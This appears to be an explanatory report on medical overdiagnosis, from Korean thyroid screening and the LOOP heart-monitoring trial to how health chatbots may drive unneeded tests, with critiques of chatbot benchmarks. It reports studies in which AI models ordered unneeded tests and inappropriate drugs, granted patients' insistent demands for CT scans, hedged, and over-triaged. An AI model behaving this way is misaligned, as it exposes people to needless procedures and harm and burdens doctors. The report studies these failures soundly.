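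Overdiagnosis is more likely in older men because they are more likely to die of something else before their cancer causes symptoms. Brentnall and colleagues combined the British results with English death rates to estimate the chance that a cancer found by screening would otherwise have gone undiagnosed for 15 years. The chance was 16% for a man of 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. A single percentage for prostate screening is therefore hard to interpret without the ages of the men screened.

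Screening also saves lives. In the European trial, men invited to PSA screening had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer after 23 years, according to *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*. That is one prostate cancer death prevented for every 456 men invited, or for every 12 extra men diagnosed.

Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to the other 11. If they all have surgery or radiation, they risk incontinence and impotence, and most will gain nothing. If doctors monitor the low-risk cancers instead, the harm is much smaller. In England and Wales, only about 8% of men with low-risk prostate cancer had surgery or radiation in 2021, so screening looks considerably better than it did when doctors treated nearly everyone.

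### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening program in 1999 that didn't include the thyroid, but ultrasound became common in local clinics after a reform of the health system in 2000. Many hospitals and doctors encouraged routine health checks that offered a thyroid scan for an extra fee. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* describes how women often had one during breast cancer screening. At ten major hospitals, the number of thyroid scans almost doubled between 2001 and 2004, and the number of needle biopsies almost quadrupled.

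Doctors also had little guidance about which lumps to leave alone. The first specific Korean guideline on this came out in 2010 and recommended a biopsy for lumps larger than 5 mm, half the usual cutoff of 1 cm.

The table shows the average number of diagnoses per year. The figures up to 2016 come from the national registry data in Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, and the last figure comes from *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*.

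| Years | Thyroid cancers diagnosed per year |
|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 3,700 |
| 2005–2007 | 16,700 |
| 2011–2013 | 43,000 |
| 2014–2016 | 27,500 |
| 2023 | 35,400 |

Between 2006 and 2015, the rate of new thyroid cancer diagnoses more than doubled and then fell by almost half, but the death rate stayed about the same, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. Over a longer period, the death rate declined slowly, starting in the early 2000s and continuing after diagnoses had fallen sharply. This doesn't fit a real epidemic, which should eventually have raised deaths. It also doesn't fit the idea that scans were catching dangerous cancers in time, because deaths should then have dropped as scanning spread and risen again when it declined.

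The size of the tumors also suggests overdiagnosis. Park and colleagues reviewed the records of 5,796 patients and found that tumors under 2 cm accounted for 94% of the rise in diagnoses between 1999 and 2008. The median size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Even tumors supposedly found because of symptoms had a median size of 9 mm in 2008, which is usually too small to feel, so many of these patients had probably had a scan too. Regions where more people had scans also had more diagnoses.

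About nine in ten patients had surgery, and most of them needed thyroid hormone pills for the rest of their lives. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation. The surgery damaged the parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, in 11% of these patients and paralyzed a vocal cord in 2%.

MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions* reports that in 2014 a group of Korean physicians used print and television to urge people without symptoms not to have thyroid scans. Within a year, thyroid operations fell by 35%.

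Oh and colleagues point out that diagnoses had peaked in 2012, two years before the physicians' appeal, so the appeal doesn't explain the whole decline. They think new guidelines on examining thyroid lumps may have started it and the public debate may then have sped it up. Diagnoses have been rising again, partly reversing the decline, and in 2023 thyroid cancer was once more the country's most common cancer, according to *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* (Jung and Jung, 2026).

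Some Korean doctors worry that the backlash against overdiagnosis went too far. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that the yearly death rate from thyroid cancer was 0.76 per 1,000 among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 per 1,000 among those diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may now be missing dangerous cancers.

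But these are deaths per patient, and that rate goes up whenever doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, even if no more people die. This explains only part of the increase, because diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak, which would raise the rate by a factor of 1.8 at most, but the rate rose by a factor of 3.6. Some of the rest probably comes from shorter follow-up. Patients diagnosed in 2018 had at most two years of follow-up, and the death rate is higher in the first years after diagnosis because the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill quickly. Missed cancers may also account for some of the increase, but deaths in the population as a whole didn't rise.

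### How much of the worldwide rise is overdiagnosis

Thyroid cancer diagnoses have risen in many other countries, and researchers still disagree about how much of this is overdiagnosis. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.7 million excess diagnoses in 63 countries between 2013 and 2017. It accepts that overdiagnosis is the main cause, but argues that it can't be the only one, because tumors larger than 4 cm and advanced cancers have also become more common. In the United States, deaths among people with advanced disease rose by 2.9% a year from 1994 to 2013. Druszcz and colleagues suggest obesity, pollution and radiation as other possible causes.

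The large tumors are good but not decisive evidence that overdiagnosis doesn't explain the whole rise. Park and colleagues note that slow-growing thyroid tumors can become large, and even reach the lymph nodes, before a scan finds them. The proposed alternatives also look too weak to explain most of the rise. Druszcz and colleagues cite a 16% higher risk of thyroid cancer with obesity. Even if an entire population went from lean to obese, diagnoses would rise by only 16%, whereas American diagnoses have risen by 250% since 1990.

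At the other extreme, Francis and colleagues estimate that 72% to 94% of papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed in the United States from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnosed, or roughly 550,000 to 730,000 people. Their simulation assumes that the real risk of the disease rose by 1% a year, but the result hardly changes with a 3% rise. However, they count a cancer as overdiagnosed if the patient would have died of something else first, even if the cancer would have grown into a troublesome lump. The usual definition excludes cancers that would have caused symptoms, so it would give a lower share.

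The two sides disagree less than it sounds. Most of the rise seems to be overdiagnosis, and a smaller part seems to be a real increase, which the scans make very hard to measure.

### Screening that nobody planned

Thyroid cancer screening spread in South Korea through individually defensible steps, without anyone deciding to screen the country. Clinics offered scans, healthy people paid a small fee for peace of mind, doctors took samples of the lumps, and surgeons removed the confirmed cancers.

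Chatbots could produce the same result if they often suggested neck scans to people who mention tiredness or a lump in the throat. Heart-rhythm monitoring and chance findings on scans could lead to similar problems.

Suppose such advice led to a million extra thyroid scans in people with no serious disease, 10% of them had a small cancer, and doctors found one in ten of those cancers. The scans would lead to 10,000 diagnoses. If doctors treated these patients as Korean doctors did in the early 2010s, about 9,000 would have surgery. Roughly 1,000 of those would have damaged parathyroid glands afterward, and 180 a paralyzed vocal cord. The harm would probably be smaller today because doctors treat these cancers less aggressively. By 2018, 15% of Korean patients had no thyroid surgery, and more than half of the operations removed only part of the gland.

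A chatbot could also prevent some of this by explaining, before anyone books a scan, that small thyroid cancers are common and usually harmless. Doctors don't reliably give patients this kind of information. Piessens and colleagues cite a study of German gynecologists in which none mentioned overdiagnosis when women asked about the possible harms of a mammogram.

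## How AI advice leads to tests and what follows them

South Korea's surge in thyroid cancer diagnoses began with scans that clinics sold to healthy people. A chatbot can give people reasons to want tests. It might suggest one to ask the doctor for, explain a borderline blood result, interpret readings from a watch, or recommend screening that guidelines advise against. There seems to be no study showing that chatbots have caused overdiagnosis in a population this way. The link is inferred partly from what models recommend in experiments and partly from what happened when people got extra tests for other reasons.

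### Why more tests find more abnormalities

Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so the other 5% get an abnormal result. If healthy people each have 20 such tests and the tests are independent, about 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰) will get at least one abnormal result.

| Tests | Healthy people with at least one flag | Average flags per healthy person |
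|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

Real test results aren't fully independent. Several liver enzymes tend to rise together, for instance, so flags cluster in fewer people, and the share of people with at least one is somewhat lower than with independent tests. The average number of flags per person stays the same.

*Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) describes P100, a project that collected billions of data points on 108 people without symptoms. Every one of them ended up with a risk factor or a "predisease" such as prediabetes. Some of those findings were probably worth knowing, but a program that finds something in everyone gives a doctor little help in deciding whom to treat.

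American patients often see a test result flagged as abnormal before their doctor has discussed it with them, because the law requires immediate online access to results, according to Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*. A fifth of adults use chatbots to understand lab results, and a good answer could prevent a lot of follow-up. If a healthy 30-year-old's liver enzyme is barely above the normal range, the chatbot can explain how laboratories set that range and suggest asking a doctor whether to repeat the test. Or it could list every disease that raises the enzyme and recommend an ultrasound. It's unclear which kind of answer is more common.

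### Tests that models order when they play the doctor

The most striking figures on unneeded tests come from an experiment in China, which Si, Meng and colleagues reported in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. The researchers trained two people to play patients, one with asthma and one with unstable angina, a kind of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. The patients described their main complaint to ERNIE Bot, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and answered its questions from a script. The researchers varied the patient's age, wealth and four other traits across 384 consultations. They later ran 40 consultations each with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary-care doctors in the city of Luohe.

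| Who gave the consultation | Correct diagnosis | Average tests ordered | At least one unneeded test | At least one inappropriate drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot | 77% | 3.1 | 92% | 58% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 93% | 3.7 | 93% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 4.9 | 100% | 60% |
| Doctors | 25% | 2.8 | 35% | 20% |

Si and Chen's own summary, *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (2025), gives the example of a patient wheezing from asthma. The chatbot sometimes recommended antibiotics or an expensive CT scan, though guidelines support neither.

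The gap between 92% and 35% exaggerates the difference in total testing, because these are shares of consultations with at least one unneeded test. ERNIE Bot ordered only about 11% more tests than the doctors did. Si and colleagues also report that the proportion of tests that were unneeded was very similar for chatbots and doctors. If the proportions were equal, the doctors ordered almost as many unneeded tests per patient as ERNIE Bot, but concentrated them in about a third of their visits, and DeepSeek ordered about 77% more unneeded tests than the doctors.

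The drug figures have a similar problem. A prescription counted as correct if it included at least one recommended drug, and as inappropriate if it included at least one wrong one. ChatGPT listed 5.5 drugs on average and the doctors 0.65, so ChatGPT had far more chances to meet each criterion. The doctors' lighter prescribing wasn't clearly better, since they missed three-quarters of the diagnoses and untreated angina can be fatal.

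The experiment is weaker evidence about overdiagnosis than about overuse, because both patients were supposed to be ill and neither felt well and wanted a check-up. ERNIE Bot ordered more tests for wealthier patients than for poorer ones (3.3 compared with 2.9), which could matter at population scale because wealthier people can more easily pay for the tests a chatbot suggests.

Models may also order a test because the patient insists on it. Peng and colleagues also simulated a 30-year-old with a typical migraine and no warning signs who persistently asked for a CT scan. The 19 models agreed to the scan in 44% of conversations, compared with 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. GPT-5 never agreed to prescribe either kind of drug, but it ordered the scan 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini always refused the scan.

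Peng and colleagues suggest that models grant scans more readily than opioids because the harm from scans is delayed and hard to see, while opioid addiction is widely known. That's plausible, but the study didn't test it. A simpler explanation is that an unneeded scan really is less dangerous than an unneeded opioid, in which case some extra leniency makes sense. That leniency would still be a poor policy for millions of people with headaches, because some of the scans would show harmless abnormalities that need explaining.

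### Screening that guidelines don't recommend

Newer models are much better at advising against unneeded screening. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared models' advice with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care. The study tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with questions such as whether a 70-year-old man who has smoked should get screened for a swollen aorta. The table shows how often the advice matched.

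| Grade | What the task force advises | Recommendations | Match in 2025 | Match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have it (substantial benefit) | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | Have it (at least moderate benefit) | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | Decide case by case | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | Don't have it | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I | Too little evidence to say | 58 | 28% | 41% |

Three models were tested in both years and scored about the same each time, so the improvement comes from newer models. The best model in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the task force in 88% of its answers.

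Grade D matters most for overdiagnosis. It includes thyroid cancer screening for adults without symptoms, which led to widespread overdiagnosis in South Korea. The 17% of answers that didn't match didn't necessarily recommend screening, because most mismatches across the study came from hedging. An answer that lists pros and cons and ends with "discuss this with your doctor" may be harmless, but it can also lead someone to book an appointment when the answer should have been a clear "no".

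Some of the hedging came from the wording of the questions, in which the user asked for "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Without that wording, the share of answers that hedged or told the user to seek more information fell from 85% to 51%. Another model judged all the answers, so some borderline cases may be misjudged.

The low scores for grade I are harder to interpret. They suggest that models have trouble saying that nobody knows whether a test does more good than harm, which is the task force's position on 41% of its topics. The models did worst on these topics even when Johnson and Gaissmaier told them to choose a letter grade.

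The study covers people outside the usual screening ages only if the task force has a separate recommendation for them. In *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?*, Nickel, Ayre and colleagues tested age more directly by asking GPT-3.5 in March 2024 about the benefits and harms of screening at different ages. Its information about mammograms fully matched the task force's on nine of nine points for a woman of 45, five of seven at 60, and one of seven at 75. At 75 it also made up benefits. These errors would be a serious problem if current models still made them, but GPT-3.5 is now very old.

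A specialized chatbot may do better. *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that a bowel-screening chatbot gave all 50 participants advice that followed the guidelines. But their average age was 57, so the study did little to test whether the chatbot would tell an 85-year-old to stop screening.

Human health advice is far from perfect. *Cancer screening outside of age recommendations*, a population study that used the task force's age limits, found that 46% of people aged 75 to 79 had been screened outside the recommendations for at least one type of cancer. A chatbot that usually gives the official advice could well reduce screening in that age group.

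### What continuous monitoring found

A Danish trial called LOOP provides the closest controlled evidence on what happens when a device monitors people who feel well. The trial screened for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Many people who have it don't notice. Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood clot less easily, greatly reduce the risk of stroke in patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, but they can cause serious bleeding.

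Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, randomized 6,004 people aged 70 to 90, all with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter were assigned an implanted recorder that monitored their heart continuously, typically for a little over three years. If it found an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes, the team recommended anticoagulants. The rest had usual care. The table shows the results after a median of 5.4 years.

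| Outcome | Recorder | Usual care | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 196 more |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% | 165 more |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% | 11 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 9 more |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% | 1 fewer |

The increases in diagnosis and treatment are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in strokes, bleeding and deaths are not statistically significant. A later analysis, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes either.

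The recorders may have prevented some strokes. Svendsen and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction, and the best estimate was a 20% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. If the estimate is right, monitoring about 62 people for six years would prevent one stroke or other clot, which many people would consider worthwhile.

Even then, about 15 extra people started anticoagulants for each stroke or clot prevented. One likely reason is the six-minute threshold. Svendsen and colleagues cite research in which the risk of stroke rose significantly only when episodes lasted more than about 23.5 hours. If so, many of the patients took a drug for episodes that would never have harmed them. The trial can't show how many of the extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses, because some people in the other group will develop symptoms later.

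Less intensive monitoring may find the people who benefit most, because short checks are more likely to catch people whose heartbeat is irregular much of the time. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) compares LOOP with STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that invited people aged 75 or 76 to check their heart with a hand-held device twice a day for two weeks. According to Svendsen and colleagues, the invited group had a 4% lower combined rate of strokes, other clots, serious bleeding and deaths, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Only about half of those invited took part, which would have diluted any effect.

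A watch differs from the LOOP recorder in ways that could make its alerts either more or less useful:

- The implanted recorder measured the heart's electrical activity around the clock. A watch typically relies on the pulse at the wrist for its background checks and takes readings only some of the time, so it misses many short episodes. That could be an advantage if short episodes are mostly harmless.
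- At least two cardiologists checked each new case in LOOP before it counted as atrial fibrillation. A watch alerts its owner directly, and the alert may be false.
- The people in LOOP were 75 on average, and nine in ten had high blood pressure. A healthy 35-year-old with a watch has a much lower risk of stroke, and therefore much less to gain from treatment.

LOOP also didn't involve a chatbot. A chatbot that reads a watch's data could tell the 35-year-old that one odd reading probably means little, or it could point out every irregularity in two years of records. The multiple-tests calculation applies here too, because each extra night of data is another chance to find something unusual.

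### How one finding leads to another

A care cascade is the chain of further tests and treatments that one test or finding sets off. In LOOP, a recording led to a diagnosis, then to an anticoagulant and, for a few people, possibly to a major bleed. The recorders could also start other cascades. They picked up slow heart rhythms and pauses of three seconds or longer, according to *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*.

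A simple formula shows how much a cascade adds. If each test leads to *r* further tests on average, the total number of tests per original test is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. Suppose each test flags 5% of healthy people. If doctors respond to a flag by ordering one more test, *r* is 0.05 and the cascade adds only about 5% to the number of tests. If they order ten more, *r* is 0.5 and the number doubles. If they order another panel of 20, *r* is 1, and on average every panel leads to another one. Real patients would give up long before that, but the example shows why a cautious response to a flag matters so much. A chatbot that suggests repeating one test does far less damage than one that recommends a "full work-up".

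Scans can start cascades by revealing things unrelated to the patient's complaint. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a year of records from an Italian hospital and found 53 patients with an unexpected mass that looked like possible cancer. There were 35,081 visits that year, so the rate was about 1.5 per 1,000. Half of the masses showed up on CT scans, and all 53 patients had come in with complaints staff classed as non-urgent.

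Nasta and colleagues estimate that 15% to 20% of these cases could be overdiagnosis. In the earlier example, a million conversations produced 99,000 false alarms. At the Italian rate, doctors would find about 150 suspected tumors among them, of which 22 to 30 might be overdiagnosed. That is far fewer than the 99,000 wasted visits, and some of the other tumors would be dangerous cancers found by luck.

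This estimate is rough. The Italian figures include cancers that may have caused the patient's symptoms and so may not be chance findings. They leave out findings that didn't suggest cancer, such as simple cysts, which can also lead to repeat scans. The study didn't follow the patients, so it has no data on how many had biopsies or operations. Most discharge summaries didn't include a follow-up plan, which might have spared some patients needless tests and procedures but delayed treatment for others.

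### Doctors as filters and amplifiers

A doctor usually still has to agree before a chatbot's suggestion becomes a scan or a prescription. Green and colleagues interviewed 43 family doctors in Denmark, who control access to many other health services. One described heart alerts from watches as "unauthorized screening". A public screening program normally needs evidence that it improves health, but companies can sell wellness devices without such evidence. Family doctors therefore have to decide what to do about alerts whose benefit nobody has established.

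Filtering AI advice takes a doctor time even when it works. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he sometimes spends the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what ChatGPT recommended. If he succeeds, the patient avoids an unneeded test but has only five minutes left for everything else, and it may be quicker to order the test.

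Doctors can also amplify a weak signal. A watch alert that would mean little to its owner becomes harder to ignore once it is in a medical record, because a doctor who wrongly dismisses it may have to explain why. Each further test then seems like the safe choice. And people can bypass the doctor by buying blood tests or scans themselves.

The most direct evidence that chatbots affect testing is the hospital experiment in Sichuan, in which doctors ordered more tests for patients who had received a link to a chatbot. Those patients may have asked for tests they didn't need, or they may have described their symptoms better and given their doctors good reasons to investigate. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it didn't measure overdiagnosis.

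## What an evaluation would have to measure

The researchers in Sichuan counted the tests that doctors ordered for patients who had received a chatbot link. Few other evaluations of health chatbots measure what happens after the conversation. Most only grade the answers for accuracy and safety, and a chatbot can do well on both while sending too many people to the doctor.

### What HealthBench and its successors count

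HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between simulated users and an AI, along with doctors' lists of what a good or bad reply might include. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark penalizes unsafe advice only if a doctor listed that advice for that conversation. The same presumably applies to unneeded care, so a reply that recommends an unnecessary scan would lose points only if a doctor had listed that scan.

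The part of HealthBench that tests urgency also includes very few people who should stay home. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from five public sources, including HealthBench's conversations about emergency referrals. Panels of five emergency physicians rated most of the cases on the four-level scale from the ChatGPT Health study. The table shows the number of cases with one clear answer.

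| Correct level | HealthBench cases | Cases from all five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 10 | 77 |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 38 | 110 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 14 | 78 |
| Emergency room now | 188 | 262 |

A model that sent all 250 of these HealthBench users to the emergency room would choose the right level 75% of the time. Ten home-care cases are also far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. If a model recommended a doctor in three of them, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

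Other benchmarks have similar gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks, including HealthBench. Only 2.7% were about preventive care. Only 5.2% included lab results, although a fifth of American adults use chatbots to understand their own. Wearable data appeared in 17.7%, but it was mostly things like step counts and sleep logs, so the benchmarks probably contain few irregular-heartbeat alerts.

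OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, tests clinicians' tasks. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. But a test of clinicians' tasks can't show how often a chatbot sends worried people to the clinic unnecessarily.

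At least one recent evaluation counts tests. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes simulated cases in which Microsoft's system was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The same method could measure overuse if it included patients who need no tests.

### Ratings of unsafe and misleading answers

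Draelos and colleagues also had doctors rate 888 answers that four chatbots gave to questions such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Depending on the chatbot, the doctors rated 22% to 43% of answers as problematic and 5% to 13% as unsafe, meaning that a patient who acted on them could come to harm.

The instructions for raters list antibiotics for a viral illness as an example of "problematic content", not of unsafe advice, so the unsafe rates of 5% to 13% may leave out some unneeded antibiotics. Raters had categories for missing information and missing questions, but none for recommending too much care. Under these rules, adding "see your doctor" to an answer could make up for a missing warning and would rarely lower the chatbot's rating. An answer was acceptable if a board-certified physician would have written it, so advice that copied doctors' own overuse would also pass. The chatbots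 date from late 2024, and only one doctor rated the answers to each question.

An audit in BMJ Open had more alarming results. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

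The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots toward misinformation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. This is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots repeat myths, though the researchers acknowledge that it may exaggerate how often chatbots do so in ordinary use. It also can't show how often a chatbot tells someone with a sore throat to see a doctor.

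The audit's definition of a bad answer also favors referral. It counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance, so an answer that sends the person to a professional would almost never be counted as problematic. Nicholas Tiller, who led the audit, praised a chatbot that refused to suggest alternatives to chemotherapy and recommended a medical professional. He was right to praise it, but applying the same standard to colds would reward over-triage.

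Newer chatbots may make fewer such errors. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reviewed 44 answers that chatbots such as ChatGPT 5.5 gave about a wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of them and no potentially harmful advice.

### Written cases in realistic proportions

Vignettes are still the cheapest way to measure errors in both directions, provided they include enough minor complaints. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 860 different cases. Repeating the same ten cases 86 times each is not enough, because a model's errors on those ten may not be typical.

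The test can include 900 minor complaints and 900 emergencies, even if real users bring 99 minor complaints for every emergency. Evaluators can then weight the results to match the real mix of users, provided that mix is known.

*AcuityBench* shows why the direction of errors matters. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered the 527 clear cases twice, once by choosing one of the four levels and once as they would in conversation. Another model then judged which level each conversational answer recommended. The table averages the results for the twelve models.

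| Result | Chose a level | Answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71% | 71% |
| Over-triage, all cases | 18% | 5% |
| Under-triage, all cases | 12% | 24% |
| Over-triage, excluding emergencies | 36% | 9% |

Average accuracy was the same for multiple-choice and free answers, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden a large shift from too much care to too little. If free answers are closer to what users get, multiple-choice tests may greatly overstate false alarms. The model that judged the answers was imperfect, but it agreed with human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other.

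Linzmayer and colleagues ran each case five times and scored only the most common answer. That's reasonable for comparing models, but each user gets only one answer. If a model sends someone with a harmless rash to the doctor in two runs out of five, it is scored as correct, yet about 40% of people who describe the same rash would be told to see a doctor unnecessarily. An evaluation meant for whole populations should average the scores from all the runs.

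Many cases also have no agreed answer. The physicians disagreed substantially on 217 of the 667 cases they rated, including 37% of the posts from a Reddit medical forum. Linzmayer and colleagues analyze these separately, which is better than forcing an answer. But a small change in a model's threshold for recommending care could affect these cases most, so leaving them out of the main score could hide a large change in demand for care. One solution is to report how often the chatbot tells users with such cases to see a doctor, and how often doctors would.

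However good the cases are, a vignette can't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

### Simulated patients

A vignette usually gives the chatbot all the facts at once. In a simulated conversation, an actor or another model plays the patient and reveals some facts only when asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scoring a chatbot's advice only after it has had a chance to ask questions and get scripted answers. Simulated conversations can show whether the chatbot asks about the detail that distinguishes a migraine from a bleed around the brain, and whether its advice changes when the patient is frightened.

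*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models responded that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given a complete history, rising to only 13.8% when given 20% of the information.

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a safe system should escalate more readily when information is missing, because one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. They are right that the two errors aren't equally bad, but how readily the system should escalate depends on how many false alarms one miss outweighs. They consider a missed bleed orders of magnitude worse than an unneeded scan. If it were 1,000 times as bad, anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bleed should have a scan, which could mean scanning a large share of people with headaches.

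A fair test would include headaches that the chatbot could recognize as harmless by asking the right question, and would count the unneeded scans that result when it doesn't.

Whoever writes a simulated patient's script knows which facts matter, but a real patient may not, and this weakness is hard to fix. In the Oxford trial, the same models did much worse with volunteers than when given the full scenarios directly.

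### What the Boston clinic study measured

Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. A physician watched each chat by video call, and the clinician who later saw the patient received the transcript. Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the appointment. The preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, and Google announced it in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

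The study mainly measured safety, the quality of the conversations, and what patients and clinicians thought of them. The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, which is reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 per million chats.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for 33 of 44 visits. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because the chatbot, AMIE, had made the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possible diagnosis.

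The study wasn't designed to measure effects on demand. Everyone in it already had an appointment, and clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. It had no comparison group, and its outcomes didn't include the number of visits, tests or antibiotics.

Some of that information was available. Three doctors reviewed eight weeks of each patient's medical records, including lab results and scans, to establish the final diagnosis. They could also have counted the tests and prescriptions and compared them with those from the clinic's roughly 1,350 other urgent-care visits in the same period. The comparison would have been rough, since the participants were volunteers and younger than the clinic's usual patients, but it might have revealed a large effect.

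Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans for tests and treatment as less cost-effective and less practical than the clinicians' plans, which is the only hint of overuse. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it couldn't examine patients or read their records, while the clinicians could do both and also had the transcript of its chat with the patient. Nobody treating the patients saw AMIE's plans, so they couldn't have led to extra tests. But in 57% of the surveyed visits, clinicians thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did, and the study didn't measure whether they ordered more tests or fewer.

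Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure their effect on doctors' workload, according to Hits Radio.

### How many people a trial needs

Trials that could measure this are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials with real-world data.

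Suppose a trial gives half of its participants access to a chatbot and counts how many people in each half see a doctor within a month. Without the chatbot, 20% would go. The number of people needed in each half, or arm, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who see a doctor without and with the chatbot. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false result to 5% if the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five.

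| Change in the share who see a doctor | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% to 20.5% | 101,400 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Even a rise from 20% to 21% means 5% more visits, which in the earlier queue model would nearly double the number of patients waiting at a clinic already at 90% of capacity. The table applies equally to a fall in visits.

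Real trials would need more people, because some participants don't use the chatbot they are given and others already use one. In Sichuan, patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link. If the chatbot raised visits by one percentage point among the 17% who used it, the difference between the arms would be 0.17 points, and the trial would need about 870,000 people per arm. If everyone in one arm and 30% of the other used a chatbot, the trial would need about 52,000 per arm.

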